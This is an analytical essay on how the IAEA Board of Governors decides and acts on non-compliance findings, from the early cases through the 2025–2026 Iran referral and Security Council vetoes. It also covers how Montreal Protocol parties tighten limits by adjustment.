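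The Board found North Korea in non-compliance on 1 April 1993, weeks after North Korea had announced that it would leave the NPT. China and Libya voted against the finding. China could also veto sanctions in the Security Council, so its vote was an early sign that the finding might have little effect. The Council asked North Korea to meet its obligations but did not punish it. In 1994 the United States negotiated a separate agreement with North Korea, and the IAEA had to adapt its inspections and reports to terms it had little influence over.

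Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, announced in December 2003 that he would give up his nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes. British and American specialists had already visited more than ten Libyan sites without telling the IAEA, which had known nothing of the nuclear programme. In March 2004 the Board found Libya in non-compliance, but praised its cooperation and asked ElBaradei to inform the Security Council "for information purposes only". The Council welcomed Libya's decision to abandon the programmes. Goldschmidt takes this as proof that a non-compliance finding need not lead to punishment.

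Syria's case was much slower. Israel bombed a building at Dair Alzour in September 2007, and inspectors first visited the site in June 2008. They found particles of processed uranium, but Syria had already cleared and levelled the site, and it refused to let them visit several other locations. Goldschmidt thought the Board should have given Syria 30 days in November 2008 to allow access and then asked for a special inspection. In May 2011 Yukiya Amano, who had succeeded ElBaradei, reported that the building was very likely a reactor that Syria should have declared. The Board made its finding about two weeks later. Almost all of the delay came before Amano's report, but the Board shares the blame because it could have used paragraph 19 much earlier.

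Findlay points out that support for findings fell with each vote, from 31 states on Iraq to 28 on North Korea, 22 on Iran and 17 on Syria. He calls this stark evidence for the view that the Board has become more politicized. The evidence is weaker than he suggests, because there were only four votes, and they leave out Romania and Libya, where the Board acted without a vote. The cases also differed, since inspectors in Iraq in 1991 could examine equipment in a defeated country, while those in Syria had to draw conclusions about a building that no longer existed. Even so, the 17 votes for the Syria finding came from less than half of the Board, and the resolution passed only because abstentions do not count.

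South Korea found the undeclared experiments in June 2004, while preparing its first declaration under the Additional Protocol. Scientists at a state laboratory had separated a little plutonium and enriched a little uranium. The government insisted it had not known about the work or authorised it. In November the Board adopted no resolution. Its chair expressed serious concern but noted that the quantities were small, that South Korea had cooperated and that nothing suggested the experiments were continuing.

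The Agency followed clues in published documents and found that Egypt had failed to declare 67 kilograms of imported uranium tetrafluoride, 3 kilograms of uranium metal, 9.5 kilograms of thorium compounds and some fuel rods containing uranium enriched to 10%. Between 1990 and 2003, Egyptian scientists had also irradiated small amounts of uranium and thorium and dissolved them in undeclared laboratories. The Board again accepted a summary by its chair, but this time it did not ask for the report to be made public.

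### Gravity, cooperation or alliances

Carlson compared these cases, leaving out Syria's and adding Iran's. By his account, all seven states had produced undeclared fissile material, the kind usable in a bomb, although Egypt's experiments were tiny and separated none. Unlike South Korea and Egypt, the five states that received findings also had nuclear programmes with possible weapons-related elements, at least at the planning stage, and intended to produce fissile material on a larger scale. On this evidence, the seriousness of the conduct fully explains why only those five received findings.

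Cooperation does not explain when the Board finds a state in non-compliance, since Romania and Libya both cooperated and the Board still made that finding. Their cooperation did affect what followed, because the Board reported both for information only.

Alliances could explain why the Board spared South Korea and Egypt, both close partners of the United States, but they fit less well with its findings against Romania, whose new government was on good terms with the West, and Libya, which was repairing its relations at the time. Goldschmidt suggests more specific political reasons. The Board had not yet found Iran in non-compliance for much worse violations, and a finding against South Korea would have embarrassed a participant in the talks on North Korea's nuclear programme. Goldschmidt ran the safeguards department at the time, so his view deserves weight, but he gives no direct evidence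 of what the governors were thinking.

The explanation based on the seriousness of each case has two weaknesses. Carlson chose and scored his factors after the Board had decided, and Romania fits them awkwardly. Romania and South Korea both reported small, old experiments themselves and then cooperated. South Korea's experiments were arguably more serious, since they produced about 0.7 grams of plutonium, seven times as much as Romania's, and enriched some uranium to as much as 77%. Carlson can point to Romania's planned weapons programme as a difference. But in 1992 Blix told the Board that small quantities did not excuse a state from its obligations, and in 2004 the Board cited small quantities as one reason for leniency.

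The accused government's attitude may explain the change. Romania's leaders wanted a finding against the regime they had replaced, whereas South Korea fought to avoid one. By the time of South Korea's case, "non-compliance" had also become a much more damaging term because governments associated it with North Korea and Iran. The seriousness of the violations probably explains why the Board acted against states that wanted a bomb, while politics probably mattered more in the minor cases. Eight cases are too few to separate these explanations with much confidence.

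Egypt is harder to excuse than the small quantities of material suggest. Goldschmidt notes that the Board did not consider it trivial when Iran tested centrifuges with only 1.6 kilograms of uranium gas. Some of Egypt's work had appeared in scientific journals, but accepting publication as an excuse would let any state publish something about a secret experiment and later call its failure to declare it an oversight. Goldschmidt accepts that neither Egypt nor South Korea showed signs of military involvement or a policy of concealment. Carlson blames problems such as poor training and weak regulators. That reasonably supports a mild response, but the Board could have found non-compliance and still responded mildly, as it did with Libya and Romania.

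### Separating facts from verdicts

The main advantage of separating the report from the vote is that inspectors do not have to act as judges. They must keep working in a country after reporting on it, and they depend on its officials for access. Governments are also more likely to accept measurements from people who have no vote on the consequences.

A vote by governments also adds political weight that inspectors cannot supply. All five permanent members of the Security Council normally sit on the Board, and the Council is the only body that can impose UN sanctions. Acton (2009), in *Deterring Safeguards Violations*, calls enforcement the main weakness of the non-proliferation regime. If inspectors alone could make a finding, it might reach the Council before any government had committed to act on it. The Board's vote on Syria did not secure that commitment, but the opposition of Russia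 and China showed that it was missing.

Governments have still put pressure on the inspectors despite the separation. In 1997, the United States and Britain feared that a major report the Secretariat was preparing on Iraq would be too positive, and their ambassadors told Blix to "stick to the facts". Robert Einhorn, a senior American official, travelled to Vienna several times to contest questions that the head of the Iraq team wanted to close. The Secretariat closed several of them anyway. It also resisted France, Russia and China, which wanted it to stop investigating the past. According to Findlay, such opposing pressures can leave the Secretariat room to write a balanced report. The Secretariat loses that protection when the powerful states agree.

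Splitting the work also blurs responsibility. The Secretariat can say that only the Board decides, and the Board can say that the inspectors never used the word "non-compliance". Findlay notes that governments and officials sometimes say "the Agency" to hide which of the two they mean. This makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether a delay came from gaps in the evidence or reluctance to act on it, and Syria's case involved both.

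### Proposals for automatic findings

Goldschmidt wants the Board to treat every special report on a single state as a report of non-compliance, unless the report explicitly states otherwise. The Secretariat would no longer have to choose between "failure" and "breach". The Board would still decide whether to make a formal finding, so only the first step would be automatic. He also wants the Board to correct its record by finding South Korea and Egypt in non-compliance and reporting both to the Security Council for information only. To make the consequences more predictable, Goldschmidt (2008) also proposes a standing Security Council resolution and a model agreement that would give inspectors more authority in states found in non-compliance.

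Carlson rejects Goldschmidt's approach as too rigid. He argues that the Statute requires the Board to use its judgement, which it can do without acting politically, and that sending minor breaches to the Security Council would trivialise non-compliance. He prefers guidelines under which the Board would ask whether the undeclared work involved fissile material, whether the breaches formed a pattern, whether the state had obstructed inspectors, and how well it had kept past commitments. Australia suggested guidelines in 2004, during the debates on South Korea and Egypt, but the Board had not adopted any by 2009.

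The fear of trivialising non-compliance is exaggerated. The Board reported 100 milligrams of Romanian plutonium in 1992, and the Council was not flooded with minor cases. A more serious risk is that if each special report counted as an accusation, the Secretariat would avoid making them and mention breaches only in its confidential annual report. Goldschmidt thinks this unlikely, because hiding a case that later proved serious would ruin the Agency's credibility. But Findlay describes a tradition among inspectors, at least before the Iraq case, of not reporting problems they could not solve, to give the state time to correct them. Treating every special report as an accusation could strengthen that habit.

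Findlay is sceptical of guidelines as well as automatic rules. He expects any definition to fail in marginal cases, where the evidence is suspicious but not damning, and he thinks the Board and the Secretariat need flexibility. He is probably right that no definition would settle such cases. But the Board could keep its flexibility and still be required to publish its reasons whenever it receives a report of undeclared material and declines to make a finding. In 2004 it would then have had to explain why the small size of the quantities mattered more than it had in 1992. In 2022 Carlson was still urging the IAEA and its members to agree on what "non-compliance" means.

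## Getting from a finding to enforcement in the case of Iran

The IAEA's Board of Governors has found Iran in non-compliance twice, in 2005 and 2025, and each time it later referred the case to the UN Security Council. After the first referral, Russia and China voted for sanctions. Within ten days of the second referral, in September 2026, they vetoed a panel of experts to monitor UN sanctions that they say are invalid.

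| Date | Decision | For–against–abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| 24 September 2005 | Board finds non-compliance | 22–1–12 |
| 4 February 2006 | Board refers Iran to the Security Council | 27–3–5 |
| 31 July 2006 | Council demands that Iran suspend enrichment | 14–1–0 |
| 23 December 2006 | Council imposes its first sanctions | 15–0–0 |
| 9 June 2010 | Council imposes its broadest sanctions | 12–2–1 |
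| 20 July 2015 | Council endorses the nuclear deal | 15–0–0 |
| 12 June 2025 | Board again finds non-compliance | 19–3–11 |
| 19 September 2025 | Council votes on continuing sanctions relief | 4–9–2; relief ends |
| 20 November 2025 | Board demands information on uranium stocks | 19–3–12 |
| 10 June 2026 | Board repeats its demands | 21–3–10 |
| 9 September 2026 | Board refers Iran to the Council again | 23–3–8 |
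| September 2026 | Council votes on the panel of experts | 11–2–2; vetoed |

### From exposure to a finding, 2002–2005

In August 2002 an exiled opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, revealed that Iran was building a uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Enrichment raises the share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, to a few per cent for most power reactors and about 90% for a bomb. The plant was suspicious but not clearly illegal, because Iran's arrangements with the IAEA at the time did not require it to declare a new plant until six months before nuclear material arrived.

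After inspectors followed up, ElBaradei reported in June 2003 that Iran had failed to declare uranium it had imported in 1991. In November 2003 he reported much more serious breaches, including that Iran had secretly enriched a little uranium and separated a little plutonium, and that its concealment went back 18 years. He added that he had no evidence so far of a link to a weapons programme.

The United States wanted to send the case to the Security Council. Britain, France and Germany preferred to use the threat of a referral to bargain with Iran. In October 2003 their foreign ministers went to Tehran, where Iran agreed to suspend enrichment and sign the Additional Protocol. A month later the Board deplored Iran's breaches but avoided the word "non-compliance". The talks lasted until August 2005, when Iran rejected a European offer and restarted a plant at Isfahan that converts uranium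 into the gas used for enrichment. The Board found Iran in non-compliance on 24 September.

The finding rested on breaches described in the November 2003 report, so the Board took more than 22 months to act on evidence it already had. Restarting the Isfahan plant broke Iran's promise to the Europeans but not its safeguards agreement. So the Board acted because the talks had failed, which supports Iran's complaint that politics determined the timing.

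The Europeans can defend the delay. Iran suspended most of its enrichment work for much of that period and let inspectors use the Additional Protocol, and an early finding might have ended both. Waiting also won the votes of Russia and China, which abstained in September 2005 but voted for the referral in February 2006, after the permanent members had agreed that the Council would take no action before March. A finding in 2003 would probably have reached a Council with two permanent members unwilling to act on it.

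That defence works better for the referral than for the finding. The Board could have found Iran in non-compliance in 2003 and postponed reporting it to the Security Council, as it did in 2005. Once negotiators offered to withhold the finding in exchange for concessions, Iran had good reason to treat the finding as a penalty for refusing a deal.

### Sanctions with every permanent member on board

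The Council first asked Iran to suspend enrichment and in July 2006 made this a binding demand. Iran refused. In December the Council banned the supply of many nuclear and missile goods, froze the assets of people and companies involved, and created a committee to oversee these measures, later known as the 1737 Committee after the resolution's number. It added sanctions in 2007, 2008 and 2010.

After the referral, Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and kept enriching uranium. In April 2006 it was running a single group of 164 centrifuges, the machines used for enrichment, and by 2013 it had installed about 19,000. So a referral that all five permanent members supported did not secure compliance for years. American and European restrictions on Iran's oil sales and banks, especially from 2012, probably did more to bring it to a deal. The UN resolutions helped by giving other governments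 a legal reason to cooperate, but nobody can separate the two effects precisely.

### A clause that reversed the veto

In July 2015 Iran reached a deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. Iran accepted strict limits on its nuclear program for a number of years, including a 3.67% cap on uranium enrichment, and the UN Security Council agreed to lift its sanctions. The Western governments feared that if Iran cheated, Russia or China would veto any attempt to bring the sanctions back.

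The negotiators solved this with the "snapback" clause, which the Council adopted in Resolution 2231. A state in the deal could notify the Council that another participant had seriously failed to keep its commitments. The Council then had 30 days to adopt a resolution continuing the sanctions relief. If it didn't, the old sanctions returned automatically.

New sanctions normally need nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto, but under snapback, continuing sanctions relief had to meet that test. Any permanent member could therefore end the relief alone, and so could any seven members by withholding their support. Russia and China had in effect given up, for ten years, their ability to protect Iran from this one set of sanctions. They did so in 2015, when they wanted the deal and did not know who would later use the clause.

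The United States was the first to try to trigger snapback, in August 2020. It had left the deal in 2018, and Iran had begun to exceed the limits in 2019. The American government claimed that it could still use snapback because Resolution 2231 named it as a participant. Thirteen of the Council's 15 members disagreed, and the sanctions did not return.

Britain, France and Germany, which had stayed in the deal, triggered the clause on 28 August 2025, seven weeks before it was due to expire. They offered to extend the deadline if Iran resumed cooperation with the IAEA, addressed concerns about its uranium stockpile and returned to serious negotiations. United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief* records that only Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted for continued relief on 19 September. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal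 for a delay of about six months failed by the same margin, and the sanctions returned on 27 September.

The snapback clause also didn't require a finding by the IAEA Board, although the Board had made one in June. Britain's representative argued that a participant only had to notify the Security Council of what it believed was serious non-performance. This makes snapback fast, but it also lets the accusing participant decide whether its own accusation is strong enough.

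Kayhan's *قدردانی ایران از وتوی چین و روسیه علیه سوءاستفاده آمریکا* sets out the objections that Iran later put to the UN General Assembly. Iran argues that the three European states had no standing to invoke the clause because they had failed to honour the deal themselves. It also argues that the Council never agreed that the notification was valid, and that Resolution 2231 expired in full on 18 October 2025. Russia and China agree that the resolution expired.

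If the notification was valid, the argument about expiry fails, because the sanctions had already been back for three weeks by the expiry date. The dispute therefore depends on whether the Europeans had standing to notify. They have the stronger case on the text, since they had never left the deal and the resolution did not require the Council to approve a notification. Iran has a fair point about conduct, because it lost most of the deal's economic benefits after 2018 and the Europeans could not replace them, but this was not a defence under the clause.

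### The finding of June 2025

The second finding came from a different investigation. Inspectors had detected uranium particles at places where Iran had declared no nuclear work. Western officials suspect that the particles originated in a secret weapons programme that ended in 2003, but Iran denies ever seeking a bomb. In May 2025 the IAEA reported that Iran had still not credibly explained the particles.

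On 12 June 2025 the Board found that Iran's "many failures" since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared material and activities constituted non-compliance. Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against, and two members did not vote. Alfapress' *UN*, citing the Associated Press, notes that the Board also said some of the questions fell within the Security Council's purview. The Board did not refer them to the Council. According to DW, Iran replied that it would open a new enrichment site and install better centrifuges at its underground Fordow plant.

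Israel attacked Iran the next day. The United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June, and the fighting stopped two days later. The IAEA halted its inspections when the attacks began and withdrew its inspectors by the end of the month because it considered the country unsafe.

Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) dates the finding to June 2026 and attributes it to Iran's refusal to let inspectors into bombed sites. This is a mistake, or at least cannot refer to the original finding, which the Board resolutions of November 2025 (IAEA, 2025) and June 2026 (IAEA, 2026) both date to 12 June 2025. The date matters because a finding made in 2026 could not have contributed to the strikes of 2025.

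### Whether the finding licensed the strikes

Alvira (2026), in *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA*, writes that the finding seemed to start a serious escalation that culminated in the strikes. The timing fits that reading. Diplomacy had also not obviously ended when the strikes came, since American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet in Oman on 15 June.

But preparations for the attack started long before the vote. Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, said afterwards that he had ordered them in November 2024 and had originally planned to strike in April 2025. The United States began moving staff out of its embassy in Baghdad on 11 June, a day before the Board voted. The date of the attack may instead be explained by President Trump's 60-day deadline for Iran to reach an agreement, which had just run out.

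The vote may still have mattered. It was expected, because the IAEA had circulated its critical report at the end of May, so Israel could have timed its attack around it. No public evidence shows that it did.

Earlier events also show that a finding is neither necessary nor sufficient for an attack on a country's nuclear sites. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and the building at Dair Alzour in Syria in 2007 without a finding against either country. After the Board's 2005 finding against Iran, almost 20 years passed before anyone openly bombed the country's declared nuclear sites.

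The more plausible charge is that the finding made the strikes easier to defend politically, since a government that wanted to justify the attack could point to an official verdict issued the day before. The finding gave the strikes no legal basis, because neither a Board finding nor a referral authorises force. The IAEA's member states have declared in past resolutions, which IAEA (2025) cites, that an armed attack on peaceful nuclear facilities violates the UN Charter. The evidence shows that the finding preceded the strikes and may have helped justify them, but not that it caused them. Only internal Israeli or American records could show whether it affected the decision at all.

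Iran can act on its suspicion without that proof. It has accused the IAEA of partiality, and it now has an argument for telling inspectors less, since anything it discloses might help an attacker choose targets. Board members might also hesitate to vote for a finding if they think airstrikes could follow. So far the votes on Iran don't show such hesitation, since support for the resolutions grew after the strikes.

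### Fifteen months from finding to referral

On 9 September 2025, Iran and Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, signed an agreement in Cairo on procedures for inspecting all of Iran's declared sites, including the damaged ones. On 20 November, the Board passed a resolution demanding a full account of Iran's uranium, and Iran ended the Cairo agreement the same day. *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (Davenport, 2025) attributes the cancellation to the resolution. On this account, the Board's push for access led Iran to withdraw the only procedure it had accepted for granting that access. The procedure had produced little by then, so the loss may have been smaller than it looks.

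The new war that began on 28 February 2026 brought more attacks on nuclear sites. When the Board met in June, the Western sponsors considered a referral but left it out of their resolution, as JNS's *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran nuclear reporting* (2026) reports. They said they remained hopeful of a diplomatic solution. The Board referred the case on 9 September 2026, almost 15 months after the finding, compared with a little over four months in 2005 and 2006.

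The sponsors probably held the referral back because a threat loses its value once it is carried out, which is also why the Europeans had withheld a finding in 2003. This time the delay did not win over Russia or China, but it may have helped with others. The same 35 states sat on the Board from November 2025 to September 2026. Over that period, support rose from 19 states to 23 and abstentions fell from 12 to eight, even though the referral was the toughest of the three measures and a second war had since begun.

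### Obligations that war may have made impossible

Western governments argue that war does not suspend a safeguards agreement. Before June 2025 Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. Nobody outside Iran can now verify where the material is or whether it survived. Wells Griffith, the American ambassador to the IAEA, said the Board had to show that "safeguards obligations are not optional". If a state could refuse inspection of its most dangerous material because it had been attacked, inspectors would lose access exactly when other governments were most afraid of what it might do next.

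Iran replies that the governments demanding inspections made them impossible. Inspectors had access to its declared sites until Israel and the United States bombed those sites. The Times of Israel's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council for nuclear ‘non-compliance’* reports that Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, accused these governments of attacking safeguarded facilities and then using the disruption as a pretext for a resolution. The United States took part in the bombing and also sponsored the resolutions. Iran also points to Israel, which has never joined the NPT and does not accept inspections of all its nuclear facilities.

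Russia, China and Iran said in a joint statement that the referral had no legal basis and risked politicizing a technical matter. At the Council in October 2026, Russia argued that the strikes had directly hindered verification and that Iran had continued to allow some inspections at undamaged sites, according to Sada El-Balad's *روسيا ترفض مناقشة الملف النووي الإيراني بمجلس الأمن وتدعو لحل سياسي للأزمة*.

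Iran's argument is convincing for collapsed tunnels and for sites that the United States is still threatening to bomb, but it does not cover everything the Board wants. Inspectors have been able to work at the Bushehr nuclear power plant, which Russia built and supplies with fuel, so inspection in wartime is possible when Iran agrees to it. FDD's *IAEA Refers Iran’s Nuclear File to UN Security Council* (2026), from a Washington think tank that favours heavy pressure on Iran, reports that Iran admitted inspectors to several other undamaged sites until late 2025 and then stopped. Danger at Natanz does not explain why Iran closed those sites to inspectors. Iran could also report what it knows about its stockpile without letting anyone into a damaged building, though it may fear that a report would guide the next attack.

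The attacks cannot excuse Iran's conduct from 2019 until the spring of 2025, which the original finding covered, but they weaken the case for treating the lost access as further proof of bad faith. The Board would have had a clearer case if it had referred only the earlier conduct to the Council and treated the bombed sites as a separate problem, for which Iran was only partly to blame.

### The Council after the referral

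UN sanctions had returned through snapback a year before the referral, so the Council could only add to them, which Russia and China would not allow, or help enforce them. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the referral "an exercise in futility" in Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026). The Foundation for Defense of Democracies thought it worthwhile as a signal to Iran that its obligations survived the strikes. Both can be right, because the referral could send that signal without action by the Council.

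Enforcement was already failing. The 1737 Committee formally existed again, but a day after the referral The National (2026) described it as largely paralysed, with no chair and no panel of experts to investigate violations. In mid-September the United States asked the Council to extend the panel's mandate for a year. Eleven members voted in favour and Pakistan and Somalia abstained, but Russia and China blocked the proposal by voting against it (Euronews, *Russia, China block US push to maintain UN oversight of Iran sanctions*, 2026).

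The snapback mechanism drafted in 2015 restored the old sanctions automatically, so a veto could not stop them, but a working panel to monitor them still needed a new Council decision, which could be vetoed. Without investigators, a government that trades arms with Iran runs less risk of exposure. Mike Waltz, the American ambassador to the UN, alleged that Russia had sent Iran fighter aircraft and armoured vehicles in late 2025. If true, this would give Russia a direct interest in having no panel. Waltz said that the United States would set up its own panel and invite other countries to join, according to JNS's *Waltz blasts Russia, China for killing Iran snapback sanctions panel*. A veto could not block such a panel, but states that reject the sanctions could easily dismiss its reports as American accusations.

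Under a 2022 rule, the General Assembly must debate every veto within ten working days. At the debate on 1 October, China blamed the impasse on the American withdrawal from the deal and on "two rounds of strikes against Iran in the midst of negotiations", according to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026). The debate obliged Russia and China to explain their votes but could not overturn them.

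The Council took up the referral on 27 October. Russia and China tried to keep it off the agenda but lost by 11 votes to two, with Pakistan and Somalia abstaining. The same split had stopped the panel in September, but the veto does not apply to procedural votes, so the discussion went ahead. Grossi told the members that Iran had still not given the information and access he had requested, except at Bushehr. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) described the referral as largely symbolic because of the veto.

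On 13 November Grossi reported that the Agency could not verify the state of Iran's uranium stocks or rule out diversion, according to the Persian text in Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026). Five days later he proposed "gradual, technical steps" to bring inspectors back. Gharibabadi had already ruled out access to the damaged sites until the war ended permanently and the United States met Iran's conditions, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* (2026). Whether inspectors return now depends mainly on negotiations between Iran and the United States, and neither the Board nor the Council has much influence over those talks.

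## Tightening limits without a new treaty under the Montreal Protocol

An adjustment under the Montreal Protocol changes the limits for all 198 parties at once. No party can veto it, whereas any permanent member of the UN Security Council can veto new sanctions on Iran. Like a hazard declaration, an adjustment is made without accusing any party, but it changes what every party must do.

### From a proposal to a binding limit

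Under Article 2(9) of the Protocol, the parties can adjust the size and timing of cuts in production and consumption, as well as the figures for how much each chemical damages the ozone layer. The Secretariat must send a party's proposed adjustment to all the others at least six months before the meeting that will consider it. The parties must try to reach consensus. If they fail, a two-thirds majority of those present and voting can adopt the proposal "as a last resort", according to the treaty text published by METI, Japan's economy ministry.

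The two-thirds must include a majority of the developing countries that vote and a majority of the other parties. If 110 developing countries and 40 others vote, a proposal needs 100 votes, including at least 56 from the first group and 21 from the second. Twenty developed countries could therefore block it with only 13% of the votes. The original 1987 rule required the two-thirds to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption, which favoured the biggest users of the chemicals. The London Amendment of 1990 replaced that test with the two majorities.

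The UN Secretary-General, who acts as the treaty's record-keeper, then notifies all the parties. The adjustment takes effect six months after this notice unless the parties have chosen another date, under the clause quoted in the University of Oregon's *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*. For example, the parties adopted one set of adjustments on 7 December 1995, and the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996) gave 5 August 1996 as the date most of them would take effect. Including the six months' notice before the meeting, the procedure took at least 14 months, which is fast for a change in treaty obligations but far too slow for an emergency.

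### Substances that need an amendment

An adjustment cannot add a new substance, so the parties needed an amendment, which each state ratifies separately, to control hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs). These chemicals replaced older ones in refrigerators and air conditioners. HFCs do not damage the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. In October 2016 the parties adopted the *Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol* (UK government, British treaty series, 2024), which came into force in January 2019. According to allAfrica's *Rwanda*, 176 parties had ratified it by November 2026. The 22 that had not included Iran, Iraq, Qatar and Ukraine.

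Now that the treaty covers HFCs, the parties can tighten the HFC limits by adjustment. This would not affect the 22 states outside the amendment, which have no HFC limits. But an amendment can be useful without every state joining. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell the next year.

Adjustments cannot limit nitrous oxide, because the Protocol does not already control it. At a meeting in July 2026, Lesotho described it as the last ozone-depleting substance that the Protocol does not control. Lesotho asked only for more scientific and technical information, and withdrew that request before the meeting ended, according to the *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026) by the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which covers UN environmental talks. Much of the nitrous oxide that humans release comes from fertiliser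 and manure, and farmers have no simple substitute for either.

### Volunteers who advise the parties

Article 6 requires the parties to review their controls at least every four years using expert assessments. One panel assesses the state of the ozone layer, and another assesses the effects of its depletion on health and the environment. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) examines which uses of a chemical could end, how soon and at what cost.

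TEAP's members come from companies, universities and government agencies and are not paid for the work. The panel meets online at least once a month and in person three times a year, and told delegates that it struggles to keep its experts, particularly those from developed countries (Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025)). The Meeting of the Parties appoints the co-chairs of its technical committees for terms of up to four years.

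Industry engineers know what a factory could do without a given chemical, but their employers may have a financial stake in the answer. Edward Parson, a scholar of environmental law, argues in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) that the benefit of consulting them far outweighed the risk of bias. By his account, the engineers found ways to give up the chemicals faster than governments had thought possible, and governments then tightened the limits.

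The panels set out options, but only a party can turn one into a proposal. The University of Oregon's *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* shows that in 1995 the parties explicitly based their decision on the Article 6 assessments. One change lowered the cap on each developed country's consumption of hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which do less damage to ozone than the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) they replaced. The cap had been the country's 1989 HCFC consumption plus 3.1% of its 1989 CFC consumption, and the parties reduced the percentage to 2.8. For a country that consumed 10,000 tonnes of CFCs and 200 of HCFCs in 1989, weighted by ozone damage, the cap fell from 510 tonnes to 480.

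The parties have followed the experts much less closely on money. According to another allAfrica report, TEAP estimated that developing countries would need $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion for 2027–2029 from the Multilateral Fund, which pays their extra costs of complying. In November 2026, the 38th Meeting of the Parties in Kigali agreed on $695 million, including $335 million left over from earlier years. The previous package was $965 million (KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026)).

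Donors had complained in July that TEAP's estimates were inflated. The United States called TEAP's scenarios "maximalist", and Australia said the last package had far exceeded what developing countries needed. The large unspent balance partly supports their complaint, though money can also go unspent because projects are slow. The parties will know whether $695 million is enough only when countries meet or miss their targets.

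The scientific panel presented preliminary results of its 2026 assessment in November 2025. In its 2022 assessment, the panel expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if governments kept to existing policies.

### Adjustments since 1990

| Meeting | Main change |
|---|---|
| London, 1990 | Developed countries to end CFC consumption by 2000 |
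| Copenhagen, 1992 | The same deadline moved to 1996 |
| Vienna, 1995 | Lower HCFC cap; developed countries to end most uses of methyl bromide by 2010 |
| Montreal, 1997 | Methyl bromide deadline moved to 2005, with 2015 for developing countries |
| Beijing, 1999 | Lower limits on production for developing countries' basic needs |
| Montreal, 2007 | HCFC phase-out moved forward by about ten years |
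| Quito, 2018 | Minor HCFC uses allowed to continue, such as servicing existing fire-fighting equipment |

The first adjustments made the treaty much stricter. The 1987 text, which EUR-Lex reproduces, eventually required developed countries to halve their CFC consumption from its 1986 level. Under that text, a developed country that consumed 100 tonnes in 1986 could still have consumed 80 in 1996. The London adjustment reduced the 1996 limit to 50 tonnes, and the Copenhagen adjustment reduced it to zero, except for a few essential uses. The parties can also use the same procedure to relax a limit, as they did in Quito.

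The 2007 adjustment was the most demanding for developing countries. Under the earlier schedule, they had to freeze their HCFC consumption in 2016 at the 2015 level and end it in 2040. The new schedule uses their average consumption in 2009 and 2010 as its baseline. For a country that consumed 1,000 tonnes a year in 2009, 2010 and 2015, the annual limits changed as follows.

| Years | Old limit (tonnes) | New limit (tonnes) |
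|---|---|---|
| 2013–2014 | None | 1,000 |
| 2015 | None | 900 |
| 2016–2019 | 1,000 | 900 |
| 2020–2024 | 1,000 | 650 |
| 2025–2029 | 1,000 | 325 |
| 2030–2039 | 1,000 | 25 on average, only for servicing existing cooling equipment |

The old rules would have allowed this country 24,000 tonnes from 2016 to 2039, and the new ones allow 8,725, a cut of about 64%. The real effect was probably larger, because consumption was growing quickly and the old rules would have let countries keep increasing it until 2015. But the parties adopted the new schedule in September 2007, before the baseline years of 2009 and 2010, so a country could have raised its later limits by consuming more in those years.

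Developing countries accepted the schedule along with a promise of "stable and sufficient" money from the Multilateral Fund. In 2025 the parties considered changing the 2.5% servicing allowance but decided to keep it.

### A vote that the parties have never held

By July 2026 the parties had never used the fallback vote, for an adjustment or anything else. Megumi Seki, the head of the Ozone Secretariat, warned delegates that month that a vote would be their first failure to reach consensus in the Protocol's history, according to the Secretariat's draft report of the meeting.

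She was worried about a dispute over a seat on the Implementation Committee, which examines breaches. In November 2025 Czechia nominated itself for an Eastern European seat without the agreement of its regional group, and Russia objected. The parties postponed the election, leaving half of the committee's ten seats empty for months. In July 2026 the regional group settled on Azerbaijan after Uzbekistan withdrew, and the parties elected all five new members by acclamation (Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the Sixth Extraordinary Meeting of the Parties* (2026)).

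The possibility of losing a vote may have persuaded reluctant states to compromise on adjustments. States may also never have proposed the adjustments that would have needed a vote. Deciding by consensus gives a determined minority much more power than the treaty's text does, as the dispute over the committee showed. No party has ever voted against an adjustment and lost, so nobody knows whether a party would comply with a limit it had opposed or leave the treaty.

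### Exceptions for methyl bromide

Farmers used methyl bromide to kill pests in the soil before planting crops such as strawberries and tomatoes. Developed countries had to stop most uses by 2005, but the parties could exempt "critical" uses. A government had to show that losing the chemical would significantly disrupt a market and that growers had no technically and economically feasible alternative. A TEAP committee reviewed each request, and the Meeting of the Parties decided whether to grant it.

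The United States asked for far more than any other country. The parties could not agree on the requests in November 2003 and held their first extraordinary meeting in March 2004 to settle them. For 2005, they allowed American growers about 35% of US consumption in 1991, roughly two-thirds of all the exemptions granted at that meeting. New production and imports could supply up to 30% of the 1991 level, and the rest had to come from stocks. The limit in 2004, the last year before the ban, had also been 30%, so the ban hardly reduced American supply in its first year.

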